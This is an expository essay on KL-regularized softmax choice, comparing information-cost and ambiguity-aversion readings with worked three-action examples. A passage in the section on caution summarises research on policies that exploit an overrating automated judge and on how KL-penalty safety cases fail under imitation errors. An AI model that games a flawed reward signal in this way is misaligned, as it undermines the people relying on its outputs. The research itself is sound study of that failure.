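# Softmax and KL-Regularized Choice: Information-Processing Costs or Ambiguity Aversion?

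## Softmax, the KL penalty and two senses of caution

KL-regularized choice models an agent that weighs the expected payoff of its actions against a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard information-theoretic measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An agent that best trades off the two chooses at random, with probabilities that increase more relative to the default for actions with higher payoffs. Machine learning researchers call this rule softmax and economists call it logit.

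Several fields use the same formula but justify it differently. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace it through economics, game theory, control theory and neuroscience, and find two rather different motives for it. Some work uses it to describe decision-makers who stay near their default because they have limited resources for processing information, while other work describes decision-makers who stay there because they do not fully trust their own model of the world. Both kinds of agent solve the same mathematical problem, so it is hard to say whether they would ever behave differently, or in what sense either is cautious.

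### The objective and its solution

A policy assigns a probability to each action available to the agent. The probability of action x is p(x), and its utility, U(x), is a number that measures how much the agent values the result. If the result is uncertain, U(x) is the average utility over the possible results. The default policy, p0, gives the probabilities of the agent's actions if it did no optimizing. Many authors call it the prior or the reference policy. It might be a habit or the behaviour of a person the agent imitates.

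The KL divergence of p from p0 is the average of log(p/p0) when p picks the actions:

KL(p, p0) = sum over x of p(x) log( p(x) / p0(x) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. If the default never takes some action, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite, while dropping one of several actions that the default does take leaves it finite.

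The agent chooses p to maximize

E_p[U] − (1/beta) KL(p, p0)

where E_p[U] is the expected utility under p and beta is a positive number. The factor 1/beta converts nats into units of utility, so a large beta means a weak penalty. (Papers on language models often write beta for the strength of the penalty itself, which turns the sense around.)

Solving this takes a few lines and no calculus. The argument here follows Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Let Z be the sum over x of p0(x) exp(beta U(x)), and define a candidate policy

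q(x) = p0(x) exp(beta U(x)) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Now put both terms of the objective under a single logarithm:

E_p[U] − (1/beta) KL(p, p0) = (1/beta) × sum over x of p(x) log( p0(x) exp(beta U(x)) / p(x) )

The numerator inside the logarithm equals Z q(x), so the right-hand side is

(1/beta) log Z − (1/beta) KL(p, q)

The agent's choice of p does not affect log Z, so the best policy is the one that minimizes KL(p, q). This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at p = q, which makes q the unique best policy. This is the softmax rule, which multiplies each default probability by exp(beta U) and rescales the results to sum to one.

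The same algebra gives the value of the best policy after subtracting the penalty, (1/beta) log Z. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call this the certainty-equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent would accept in place of the whole decision. When beta is close to zero, exp(beta U) is roughly 1 + beta U, so the value tends to the default's average utility and the policy tends to the default. When beta is very large, the best action dominates the sum Z, so the value tends to the maximum utility and the agent takes the best action almost every time.

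A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus when the default policy p0 is uniform, choosing each of n actions with probability 1/n. KL(p, p0) then equals log n minus the entropy of p, where entropy, the average of −log p(x), measures how spread out the policy is. Because log n is constant, it doesn't affect which policy is best, so the objective reduces to expected utility plus a bonus of 1/beta per nat of entropy. The solution is ordinary softmax, the form that most people meet first, with p(x) proportional to exp(beta U(x)).

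In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers use the entropy bonus to encourage exploration and make policies more robust. Developers of language models use the general form in fine-tuning, where the default is the model from before that stage. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the typical constraint there.

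### Three actions

Suppose an agent can take a routine, an ambitious or a drastic action. The default heavily favors the routine action, and the drastic action has the highest utility. With beta set to 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Action | Default probability | Utility | Default × exp(utility) | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.669 |
| Ambitious | 0.09 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.182 |
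| Drastic | 0.01 | 3 | 0.201 | 0.149 |

The products add up to a Z of about 1.346. Expected utility rises from 0.12 under the default to about 0.630. Subtracting the KL penalty of about 0.333 nats leaves 0.297, which equals log Z, as it should. The agent takes the drastic action only 15% of the time, even though it is the clear favourite. Taking it every time would incur a penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, for a gross utility of 3. The net would be −1.6, which is worse than the 0.12 from keeping the default.

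Changing beta moves the agent between the two limits. At beta = 0.1, the policy's probabilities are 0.888, 0.098 and 0.013, barely distinguishable from the default, and its value is 0.129. At beta = 5, the agent takes the drastic action more than 99.9% of the time. The value is then 2.08, well short of 3, because the KL penalty subtracts 0.2 for each of 4.6 nats.

The default matters as much as beta does. With beta still at 1 and the same utilities, a uniform default gives a policy of 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. Most of the restraint in the table therefore came from the default probability of 0.01 in its last row.

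### Two readings of the penalty

On the information-cost reading, 1/beta is the utility the agent gives up per nat of information processing. Ortega and colleagues describe deliberation as turning a prior policy into a posterior one. The agent starts with the default's probabilities and sharpens them as it examines its options, until its resources run out. The agent in the table has no aversion to the drastic action and would take it every time if deliberation required no resources. Rational inattention, the economic theory of agents who choose what to learn about the state of the world, belongs to the same family of models. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) has the agent maximize expected payoff minus an information cost, and traces the link from the usual entropy-based cost to the logit rule. The usual cost is mutual information, the average KL divergence between the agent's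 choice probabilities in each state of the world and its overall choice frequencies, so those frequencies serve as the default.

The ambiguity reading explains the KL penalty as an agent's distrust of its own utility estimates. Economists separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, most people would rather bet on a box with a known, even mix of black and white balls than on a box with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single guess about the unknown mix can explain both choices. An agent with a KL penalty can behave similarly. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that the penalty is equivalent to an imagined adversary who worsens the agent's payoffs but is penalized for doing so. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*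 (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats the penalty as a hedge against worst-case changes to the reward, drawn from a limited set. On this reading, a small beta describes an agent with a powerful adversary, or one with little faith in its utility estimates. It takes the drastic action 15% of the time because the estimate of 3 might be too high.

The probabilities 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149 don't favour either reading. Telling the two apart requires changing something about the agent or its problem, such as its computing power. More computing power plausibly makes thinking easier without making the utility estimates more trustworthy. Both readings can also apply to the same agent. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) models a decision-maker who faces attention costs and also doubts her prior beliefs, and treats these as separate frictions.

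### Closeness to default and pessimism

Someone who calls such an agent cautious might mean that it seldom takes actions that the default seldom takes (closeness to default), or that it assigns lower value to actions that could turn out badly (pessimism). The two often go together in people, because we often have reason to fear what we rarely do, but they are separate in the formula.

The softmax rule keeps choices close to the default because no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(beta × the gap between the highest and lowest utility). In the example that cap is about 20, and the drastic action's probability grew fifteenfold. If its default probability had been one in a million, its final probability would have been below one in 49,000. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe this as the safety case for the KL penalty,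 since very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the default stay very unlikely. They also explain how it can fail. If the default is a learned imitation of a trusted person, then in unfamiliar situations a good imitator gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it cannot rule them out. An agent pursuing reward can amplify that probability. Their proposed replacement, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", relies on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

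Pessimism does not require a default. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) can hold a set of admissible ways to evaluate a policy without assigning probabilities to them. It values each policy by the least favourable member of the set and picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Such an agent need not behave like anyone else. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues informally that a pessimistic agent could still do modestly better than its human mentor, and so better than an agent that only imitates the mentor.

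In the three-action example, the two senses of caution can lead to very different choices. The softmax rule depends only on each action's default probability and its utility. Suppose the drastic action's utility of 3 is really an average of equal chances of 16 and −10. The softmax agent still takes that action 15% of the time, so it has about a 7% chance of ending at −10. An agent that judged actions by their worst result would never take it. Suppose also that the routine action, whose average is 0, could go as low as −2, while the ambitious one never falls below 0.5. The worst-case agent would then always take the ambitious action, a policy 2.4 nats from the default, about seven times as far as the softmax agent's.

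The ambiguity reading has pessimism built in, since it involves an adversary, but this pessimism does not depend on evidence that an action is dangerous. In Ortega and Lee's game, the adversary's best charge against an action depends on how far the agent has raised that action's probability above the default. An action that is likely enough under the default attracts little or no extra charge, however badly it might end.

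The gap has practical consequences when the utilities are wrong. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a small model in which a language model usually produces a good output and occasionally one of many bad ones, which an automated judge overrates. If bad outputs make up 1% of the default distribution, and the judge scores them one point above the good output when an expert would score them one point below, the judge's average score on a sample of typical outputs is off by just 0.02, which is easy to miss. Yet optimizing against the judge with beta at 5 raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%, even with the KL penalty. The penalty slows the change but doesn't account for errors in the judge's scores. A pessimistic agent could account for them, but only if someone specified which scores could be wrong and by how much.

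Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried the opposite combination. They trained a reward model, the component that scores a language model's outputs, to give relatively low scores to the policy that was exploiting it, while still fitting the human preference data. Then they optimized a policy against it with no KL penalty. On a standard summarization dataset, the resulting policy ended up far from the dataset's distribution in KL terms, and it generally matched or beat the leading methods they compared it with. They argue that distance from the data is only a rough guide to how unreliable a score is, so a KL penalty is too lax for some policies and too strict for others. The experiments cover only summaries and film reviews, where a bad output does little harm, but they show that a policy can move far from its default without exploiting inflated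 scores.

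## An agent that runs out of time to think

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, developed the information-cost reading by starting from the question of what form a cost of deliberation would have to take. They have in mind agents like an antelope that has just seen a predator. If it compared every escape route before moving, it would probably be eaten, so it has to run in a direction that is merely good enough.

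An agent uses time, energy or some other resource to move from its default, or prior, policy to its posterior policy. Ortega and Braun wanted to derive the form of that cost instead of assuming it.

### Why the cost is a KL divergence

Ortega and Braun model deliberation as a series of steps, each of which rules out some possibilities. They require the cost of a step to depend only on the probability of the possibilities that remain, given those that were open before it, and to rise as that probability falls. They also require costs to add up, so that narrowing the possibilities to a given set in two steps costs the same as doing it in one.

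Adding up does most of the work. Suppose one step leaves a set of options with probability s, and the next leaves a subset with probability t among those. The subset had probability s × t at the outset, so the cost function f has to satisfy f(st) = f(s) + f(t). The only decreasing functions that do are multiples of the negative logarithm:

f(p) = −(1/beta) log p

The axioms leave beta open.

In the example, choosing the drastic action directly, which has default probability 0.01, takes 4.6 nats of processing. If the agent first rules out the routine action, that step takes 2.3 nats and leaves two options with a combined default probability of 0.10. Choosing the drastic action from those two narrows the probability by another factor of ten and takes another 2.3 nats, so the total is the same. If the processing required were 1/p − 1 instead, it would also be higher for less probable options,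 but it would be 99 for the direct route and 9 + 9 = 18 for the two-step route, so the total would depend on how the agent divided up its thinking.

Most deliberation shifts probabilities without settling on a single action. To cover this case, Ortega and Braun give each action a potential, −(1/beta) log p0(x), which is high for actions that are unlikely under the default. Utility lowers each action's potential by U(x). Converting the new potentials back into probabilities multiplies each p0(x) by exp(beta U(x)), which gives the softmax rule, the solution to the KL-penalized problem.

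The KL divergence adds up in the same way. Suppose the agent first decides whether to take the routine action and, if not, chooses between the other two. The first decision moves the probability of the routine action from 0.90 to 0.669, a divergence of 0.198 nats. The agent reaches the second decision 33% of the time, and there it moves the split between ambitious and drastic from 90:10 to about 55:45, a divergence of 0.408 nats. Weighting the second divergence by 0.33 and adding the first gives 0.333 nats, the same as choosing among all three actions at once. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, prove that any deliberation cost that adds up over steps in this way is proportional to the KL divergence, so using a different penalty means giving up this additivity.

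In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) had earlier derived the logarithm from axioms about utility. They required that gains in utility add up and that the agent give more probability to what it values more. It follows that a gain in utility equals 1/beta times the log of a probability. This is a weaker argument for softmax because it assumes from the start that choice probabilities track utilities. Gottwald and Braun keep probabilities and utilities independent and connect them only through the optimization.

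### A trade-off that only an observer sees

An agent that explicitly maximized utility minus a deliberation cost would face a harder problem than one that just maximized utility, because it would also have to work out what its own thinking was worth. That calculation takes resources too, so the agent should economize on it as well, and so on without end. This difficulty is old, and in the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people with limited resources settle for an option that is good enough. Researchers have argued ever since about whether this counts as optimization.

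Ortega and Braun avoid the regress by stipulating that the agent "must not be able to reason about his constraints". It searches at random for the best option until its resources run out, then takes the best one it has found. An observer of many such decisions can record how often the agent takes each action and how the frequencies change when it has more resources. The KL penalty is part of the observer's description of this behavior. Gottwald and Braun's 2020 paper on free energy avoids the regress in the same way. The agent behaves as if it were trading utility against information, but it doesn't need to represent that trade-off internally.

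The agent's choices vary because its search turns up different options before the interruption. Its rule for choosing among them can be fully deterministic, such as "keep the best option so far". In the example, it takes the routine action two times in three because it often hasn't found anything better.

The answer works only if something outside the agent sets the deadline. The predator sets it for the antelope, and the designer usually sets it for a computer program. But Ortega and Braun also describe an agent that stops when it feels that further searching isn't worth the effort, and they say the best point to stop is where the marginal return equals the search cost. An agent that finds this point for itself is reasoning about its constraints, so the regress comes back.

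### Effort, slips and bits

Economists had arrived at similar models while studying mistakes. van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studied games in which players can make mistakes less likely, but only by incurring a cost for better control of their actions. van Damme and Weibull (1998), in *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs*, applied the idea to populations that gradually settle on a convention. Earlier models had selected one convention by adding random mistakes to the players' behaviour, but critics had shown that the result depended on restrictions on how the mistake rates varied. When van Damme and Weibull let players choose their own mistake rates at a cost, the original result still held in two-player, two-strategy coordination games. Players settled on the convention that is safer for someone unsure of what the other will do.

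A player in these models knows which action it wants to take. The cost term represents the effort needed to carry out that action precisely, and a departure from the best action is an error in execution.

Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, connected costs of this kind to the logit rule. Their decision-maker must exert effort to bring about any outcome it wants, and subtracts the disutility of that effort from its payoff. They gave axioms for a disutility function that produces logit choice. According to Gottwald and Braun, that function is the KL divergence, and one of the axioms is that the cost should not depend on how the decision is divided into steps. The argument from additivity therefore appeared a decade before Ortega and Braun's thermodynamic paper, though it concerned effort rather than computation.

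The model differs from the usual economic explanation of logit, in which an agent always takes the best option but its utilities include random noise. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000), points out that the model normalizes achieved utility for the number of alternatives. Suppose an agent has a hundred options, each with utility 1, and a uniform default. With a KL cost, the value of the choice is exactly 1, because the agent gains nothing by deliberating. With noisy utilities and beta at 1, the standard formula gives 1 + log 100, or about 5.6, because the agent gets the largest of a hundred noise draws. Both models give the same choice probabilities.

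*Rational Imprecision* (Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher, 2016) also starts from mistakes, but measures the cost of reducing them by the corresponding reduction in Shannon entropy. With a uniform default, this equals the KL cost. With the default in the example, the two have opposite signs. That default has an entropy of 0.36 nats and the softmax policy has 0.86, so deliberation makes the agent's behaviour less predictable, and an entropy cost would be higher for the default than for the softmax policy. The KL penalty is therefore the cost of reducing uncertainty only if uncertainty is measured relative to the default.

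In game theory the logit rule is best known from quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Each player chooses by a softmax rule and accounts for the others doing the same, so outcomes can differ from those of perfectly rational play. Ortega and Braun treat this as the special case of their model with a uniform default. The theory doesn't require a cost of thinking, because the randomness can represent errors.

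In the KL control of Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen, the default is the passive dynamics of a system, such as the way a robot arm would move with its motors off. The controller directly changes the probabilities of the next state, and the KL divergence from the passive dynamics is a penalty that represents control effort. The randomness comes from the arm and its surroundings. Ortega and Braun get the same equations for an agent in a fully deterministic world, where the randomness comes from the agent's own limits.

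Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani analysed the flow of information around the loop from observation to action and back. In their analysis, the information-processing cost is the number of bits of information that the agent's perceptions provide about its actions.

We can't tell these models apart from the formula, but they differ in what would help the agent. If departures from the best action are slips, a player needs better control and a robot arm needs stronger motors, and more time to think would help neither. More time helps only an agent that has run out of it. Some of these models also fit the example badly. An unsteady hand alone doesn't explain why an agent that wants to take the drastic action succeeds only 15% of the time.

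### Is KL a measure of computation?

A KL cost depends only on the agent's starting and final policies, not on how the agent got from one to the other, as Gottwald and Braun acknowledge in their 2020 paper. A chess player who spends an hour checking the move that habit suggested, and then plays it, has moved zero nats from the default. Copying a surprising move from a book may take the player several nats away in a second.

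Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, had earlier defended the KL divergence as a stand-in for any resource, arguing that its use must increase with the amount of information processed. They average the divergence over the situations an agent might face, which weakens the chess objection a little, since the same hour would have changed the move in other positions. But their argument doesn't show that resource use is proportional to the information processed. If thinking uses time, memory and electricity, a single number also can't settle how to weigh them against each other, as the 2020 paper concedes.

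In 2012, Ortega and Braun left it to future work to relate their information-processing costs to the time and memory an algorithm requires, the usual measures in computer science. Three years later, Ortega and colleagues still described the relation as unknown.

The physics behind the theory doesn't close the gap either. Ortega and Braun start from a gas molecule in a box. Confining it to a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p, the same form as their deliberation cost. At room temperature this is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nat, far less than any ordinary computer uses. The formula also assumes that the gas is compressed slowly enough to stay at the temperature of its surroundings. Faster compression takes more work, which is awkward for a theory about agents that are short of time. Ortega and Braun allow other devices, such as a coin, a door or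 a train, to have higher costs per nat, but then someone has to measure the cost for each one.

Gottwald and Braun's 2019 paper is the most serious attempt at an answer. They start with the smallest possible step of deliberation, which they call an elementary computation, rather than with a formula for cost. If the default is uniform, this step moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. For other defaults, it moves probability towards the option with the higher ratio of current to default probability. Any measure that rises with every such move counts as a cost function, and KL is one of many.

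Their framework allows for the difference between good and bad algorithms. Take a search for one item among 1,024. Checking the items one at a time can take about a thousand steps, while repeatedly halving a sorted list takes ten. Both searches end with the same distribution, which has a KL divergence of 10 bits from a uniform default, so the KL divergence matches the number of steps in the efficient search. This suggests treating KL as the part of the cost that no better search could remove. Gottwald and Braun support the idea with a result about splitting decisions into stages. Under the earlier cost of 1/p − 1, reaching the drastic action in two steps reduces the total from 99 to 18, whereas under KL, splitting doesn't reduce the total.

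They go too far in stating that splitting never raises the total cost under any f-divergence, the family of distance measures that includes both KL and chi-squared. The squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, belongs to this family, and under it the drastic action has a cost of 1.8 in one step and 2.7 in two. So KL is not a lower bound on every reasonable cost. Gottwald and Braun themselves offer the bound only as a suggestion and leave open what further assumptions would establish it.

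They also show that as beta rises, the softmax policy moves away from the default in a way that raises every cost function of their kind, not just KL. If one of these functions measures the real resource, an agent that chooses by softmax with a higher beta must be using more of that resource, even if nobody knows the function's exact form. But the result gives only the direction of the change, so it doesn't imply that twice the computing time means twice the beta.

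Communication is the one resource that KL measures fairly directly. Gottwald and Braun's 2020 paper describes a decision as a message that has to travel over a channel of limited capacity to whatever carries it out. If the receiver would otherwise follow the default, the KL divergence is roughly the minimum average information the sender needs to transmit. This description fits a brain directing a hand or a head office directing its branches, but the divergence is a poor measure of how long the sender took to work out what to send.

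### What should change beta

On this reading, beta reflects how much information the agent can process. Gottwald and Braun's 2018 paper sets a fixed limit on information processing rather than a fixed penalty per nat, and beta is the multiplier that makes the agent use exactly that much. In the example, a limit of 0.333 nats corresponds to a beta of 1. Tripling the limit to one nat raises beta to about 1.38 and the probability of the drastic action from 15% to 33%. Under a fixed limit, beta depends on the utilities as well as on the agent, so the two versions are not quite interchangeable.

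More time to think, a faster processor or fewer distractions should therefore raise beta, and fatigue or a tighter deadline should lower it. Practice might change the default instead. Gottwald and Braun show in the 2019 paper that, for an agent that faces many different problems, the best default is the average of the policies it ends up with. Experience can therefore bring the default closer to good choices even if beta stays the same.

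Doubts about the utilities should not change beta. Suppose the agent learns that its estimate of 3 for the drastic action came from an unreliable source, but that 3 is still the right average. It has as much time as before and deliberating takes the same resources, so its policy should not change. Ortega and Braun represent distrust with a separate parameter, a negative beta that applies to the environment's moves rather than the agent's own. An agent without that second parameter stays near its default only while its computing power is limited. With enough computing power to raise beta to 5, it would take the drastic action almost every time, however unreliable the estimate of 3.

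## An agent that plays against an imaginary adversary

An agent can arrive at the softmax rule even if thinking takes it no time or effort. On the ambiguity reading, softmax is the agent's best defense against an imaginary adversary who sees its policy and then incurs a penalty for lowering the payoffs of the actions the agent favors. Ortega and Lee proved this for a single decision, and later theorems cover records of many choices and tasks with many steps. In all of these results, the agent doubts the payoffs, whereas most economic models of ambiguity concern doubts about the probabilities of different states of the world.

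### Turning the penalty into an opponent

The proof uses convex duality, which describes a curve by its tangent lines. A convex curve is bowl-shaped, so it never dips below any of its tangents, and its height at any point is the height of the highest tangent there. We can therefore write the curve's formula as a maximization over lines and imagine someone choosing the highest line.

Here that someone is an adversary who subtracts a charge C(x) from the utility of each action x. For each charge the adversary pays a fee:

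(1/beta) × p0(x) × ( exp(beta C(x)) − 1 )

The fee rises exponentially with the charge and is lower for actions that are rare under the default. In the three-action example with beta at 1, the fee for taking one unit off the routine action is 1.55, compared with only 0.017 for the drastic action. A negative charge benefits the agent, and the adversary's fee for it is negative.

One tangent line is enough for the proof. The curve exp(t) lies above its tangent at zero, so exp(t) ≥ 1 + t, with equality only at t = 0. Take any action that the agent sometimes chooses, and set t = beta C(x) − log( p(x)/p0(x) ). Multiplying the inequality by p(x) gives

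p0(x) exp(beta C(x)) ≥ p(x) + beta p(x) C(x) − p(x) log( p(x)/p0(x) )

Now add this up over all the actions. The probabilities p(x) sum to one and the logarithms sum to the KL divergence, so dividing by beta and rearranging gives

E_p[C] − (1/beta) × ( sum over x of p0(x) exp(beta C(x)) − 1 ) ≤ (1/beta) KL(p, p0)

The left-hand side is the harm that the adversary does, E_p[C], minus the total fee. The adversary's net gain therefore never exceeds the KL penalty. It equals the penalty when t is zero for every action, which happens when

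C(x) = (1/beta) log( p(x)/p0(x) )

So the KL penalty is the most that the adversary can gain against policy p. An agent that maximizes expected utility minus the penalty is choosing the policy that does best against this opponent, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. (Ortega and Lee leave the factor 1/beta out of the fee. When beta isn't 1, this shifts every charge by the same amount, which makes no difference to the agent's choice.)

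### Why every action ends up equally good

In the example, the adversary responds to the softmax policy like this:

| Action | Utility | Adversary's change | Utility after the change | Adversary's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | +0.297 | 0.297 | −0.231 |
| Ambitious | 1 | −0.703 | 0.297 | 0.092 |
| Drastic | 3 | −2.703 | 0.297 | 0.139 |

The amount the adversary adds to the routine action's reward exactly offsets the amounts it subtracts from the other two. All three actions end up with a value of 0.297, which is the value of the softmax policy after the KL penalty.

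Ortega and Lee proved that the agent's best policy always leaves it indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent used probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 instead. The adversary's best charges would then leave the actions worth 0.588, −0.022 and −0.219. The routine action would be worth the most, so the agent could gain by shifting probability back to it. The adversary would then lower its charges on the other two. The agent has no reason to shift probability only when all three actions are worth the same.

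The agent can't gain by dropping an action either. If it always took the drastic action, the adversary would charge it 4.6. The adversary could also make the other two actions look as attractive as it liked, since it loses nothing by offering subsidies that the agent never collects.

As usual in worst-case reasoning, the agent considers for each policy the errors that would hurt that policy most. The figure of 0.297 is therefore not the agent's estimate of what the drastic action is worth. If the agent kept to its default, the adversary would subtract nothing and the drastic action would still be worth 3.

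### Choice frequencies fit both models

An economist rarely knows a person's utilities. She observes how often that person picked each option from various menus. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) asked what she can infer from such data, and compared two models.

In the first model, called additive perturbed utility, the agent faces a menu and chooses probabilities p(x) to maximize

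sum over x of [ u(x) p(x) − c(p(x)) ]

where c is a convex function, the same for every option and every menu. With c(q) = (1/beta) q log q, this is softmax with a uniform default.

In the second model, the payoff of each option is u(x) plus an unknown taste shock e(x). The agent chooses its probabilities first, and then Nature picks the shocks to minimize

sum over x of p(x) [ u(x) + e(x) ] + sum over x of f(e(x))

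where f is a convex function that makes low shocks expensive for Nature.

Their Proposition 7 states that a choice rule fits the first model if and only if it fits the second, with the same u. The functions c and f determine each other by convex duality. The equivalence is exact only if the first model allows options that the agent never picks. Some version of each model therefore predicts any choice frequencies that the other predicts, across any number of menus.

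Any test that uses only these frequencies must therefore accept both models or reject both. Softmax with a uniform default, for example, implies that the agent takes the drastic action about 7.4 times as often as the ambitious one, whether or not the routine action is available. If removing the routine action changed this ratio, the observer would have to reject softmax and both explanations for it. Fudenberg and colleagues offer both explanations, suggesting that c could represent the effort of avoiding mistakes, as in the control-cost models of van Damme and of Mattsson and Weibull, or the agent's uncertainty about its own tastes.

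The theorem doesn't rule out distinguishing the two readings by other evidence, such as the effect of more time to think or better information about payoffs. But if the agent's choices became sharper, either model could be fitted to the result afterwards, one by lowering c and the other by weakening Nature. Such an experiment separates the readings only if their supporters say beforehand what should change c and what should weaken Nature. The theorem also treats every option alike, so its softmax case covers only uniform defaults. Ortega and Lee's result allows any default but assumes a fixed set of actions.

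Even a perfect record of choices can't show whether Nature's shocks are penalties or bonuses. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a rich enough record determines u and c up to a change of units and some added terms that don't affect behavior. One of these terms is a multiple of p(x), which has no effect because the probabilities always sum to one. But adding it to c lowers all of Nature's shocks by the same amount.

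In the example with the uniform default and beta at 1, setting c(q) to q log q − q also leads to softmax, and Nature's shocks to the routine, ambitious and drastic actions are 3.17, 2.17 and 0.17. All three are bonuses, and the largest goes to the action the agent takes least. Fudenberg and colleagues describe this as a fear of regretting the options one didn't choose. Adding q log 3 to c leaves the agent's behavior unchanged but turns the shocks into 2.07, 1.07 and −0.93, so the agent now seems to fear that the drastic action is overrated.

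### The reward errors that the penalty covers

If the KL penalty is a hedge, it should be possible to list the errors it hedges against. Brekelmans and colleagues did this for the KL penalty and a wider family of divergences. Let D(x) be the amount by which the agent has overestimated the utility of action x, with negative values for underestimates. The agent has protection against every set of errors that satisfies

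sum over x of p0(x) exp(beta D(x)) ≤ 1

They call the resulting rewards the robust set. In terms of the game, these are the changes for which the adversary's total fee is zero or less. The inequality from the duality proof then gives a guarantee:

E_p[U − D] ≥ E_p[U] − (1/beta) KL(p, p0)

For any errors in the set, the agent's true average payoff is at least the value of its penalized objective. The set depends only on the default and beta, so every policy has such a guarantee, and the softmax policy has the highest one.

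A stronger penalty protects against larger errors but guarantees less:

| Beta | Guaranteed average | Worst-case changes (routine, ambitious, drastic) | Upper limit on the drastic action's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | +0.13, −0.87, −2.87 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.30, −0.70, −2.70 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.08 | +2.08, +1.08, −0.92 | 0.92 |

Brekelmans and colleagues extended the result to tasks with many steps, in which an action's utility includes the value of the situation it leads to. Their example was a small grid world, where an agent gained 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. They trained the agent with an entropy bonus at several strengths and worked out the adversary's best response to each policy. In the square just left of the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving right and raised it for moving up or down, towards the water. With a weak bonus,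 the agent almost always took the best route and the adversary could do little.

They also confirmed that the changes left all the moves in every square equally good, a sign that training had found the optimal policy. But these experiments only show the adversary that the theory predicts, and don't measure how much a trained agent loses when its rewards are actually wrong.

### A disagreement about entropy

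Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had already proved that training with an entropy bonus protects an agent against some changes to its rewards and its surroundings. In one experiment, they trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. A policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got around the obstacle, while one trained without it always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle.

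Eysenbach and Levine wrote that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine also argued in an appendix that a stronger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust to changes in reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues trace both conclusions to a missing constant. Eysenbach and Levine's condition leaves out the default probabilities, so it requires the sum of exp(beta D(x)) to be at most 1. If the rewards are exactly right, every D(x) is zero and the sum equals the number of actions. The original rewards are therefore outside the set.

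The example with a uniform default shows the problem. With the entropy bonus included, the softmax policy has a value of 3.17. No policy can average more than the highest reward, which is 3, so a guarantee of 3.17 can't hold for the original rewards. Measuring the penalty as a KL divergence from the uniform default subtracts log 3 and lowers the guarantee to 2.07. The set then includes the original rewards again, and a stronger penalty makes it larger, as one would expect.

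The correction is convincing, but it changes only the guarantee. Both analyses describe the same policy, which earns the same payoff under any given error. The set of errors also isn't unique. Brekelmans and colleagues compare theirs with a smaller set of a different shape, which Esther Derman and colleagues had derived for the same KL penalty. Both sets have the same worst case, so the agent's policy, default and beta don't determine which errors it is supposed to guard against.

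### Errors outside the set

The default policy's KL penalty is zero, so the guarantee covers only errors that don't make the policy's true average payoff lower than its estimated one. Any overestimate of one action's utility must therefore come with an underestimate of another's, but real mistakes don't have to balance. If the drastic action's true utility is 2.9 and the other two estimates are correct, the guarantee doesn't cover the error.

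A small error of this kind does little damage. With beta at 1, the softmax policy's average payoff stays above the guaranteed 0.297 as long as the drastic action's true utility is at least 0.77. If the true utility is below about −0.66, the agent would have done better to keep its default. At a true utility of −10, the softmax policy averages −1.31, compared with −0.01 for the default. With beta at 0.1, the same mistake lowers the average only to −0.04, because the agent hardly ever takes the drastic action.

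For errors outside the set, the guaranteed average falls by

(1/beta) × log( sum over x of p0(x) exp(beta D(x)) )

This follows from the same inequality. The remaining protection depends on how common large overestimates are under the default. If the drastic action's true utility is 2, the guarantee falls only from 0.297 to 0.280, but if the true utility is −10, the guarantee falls to −8.1.

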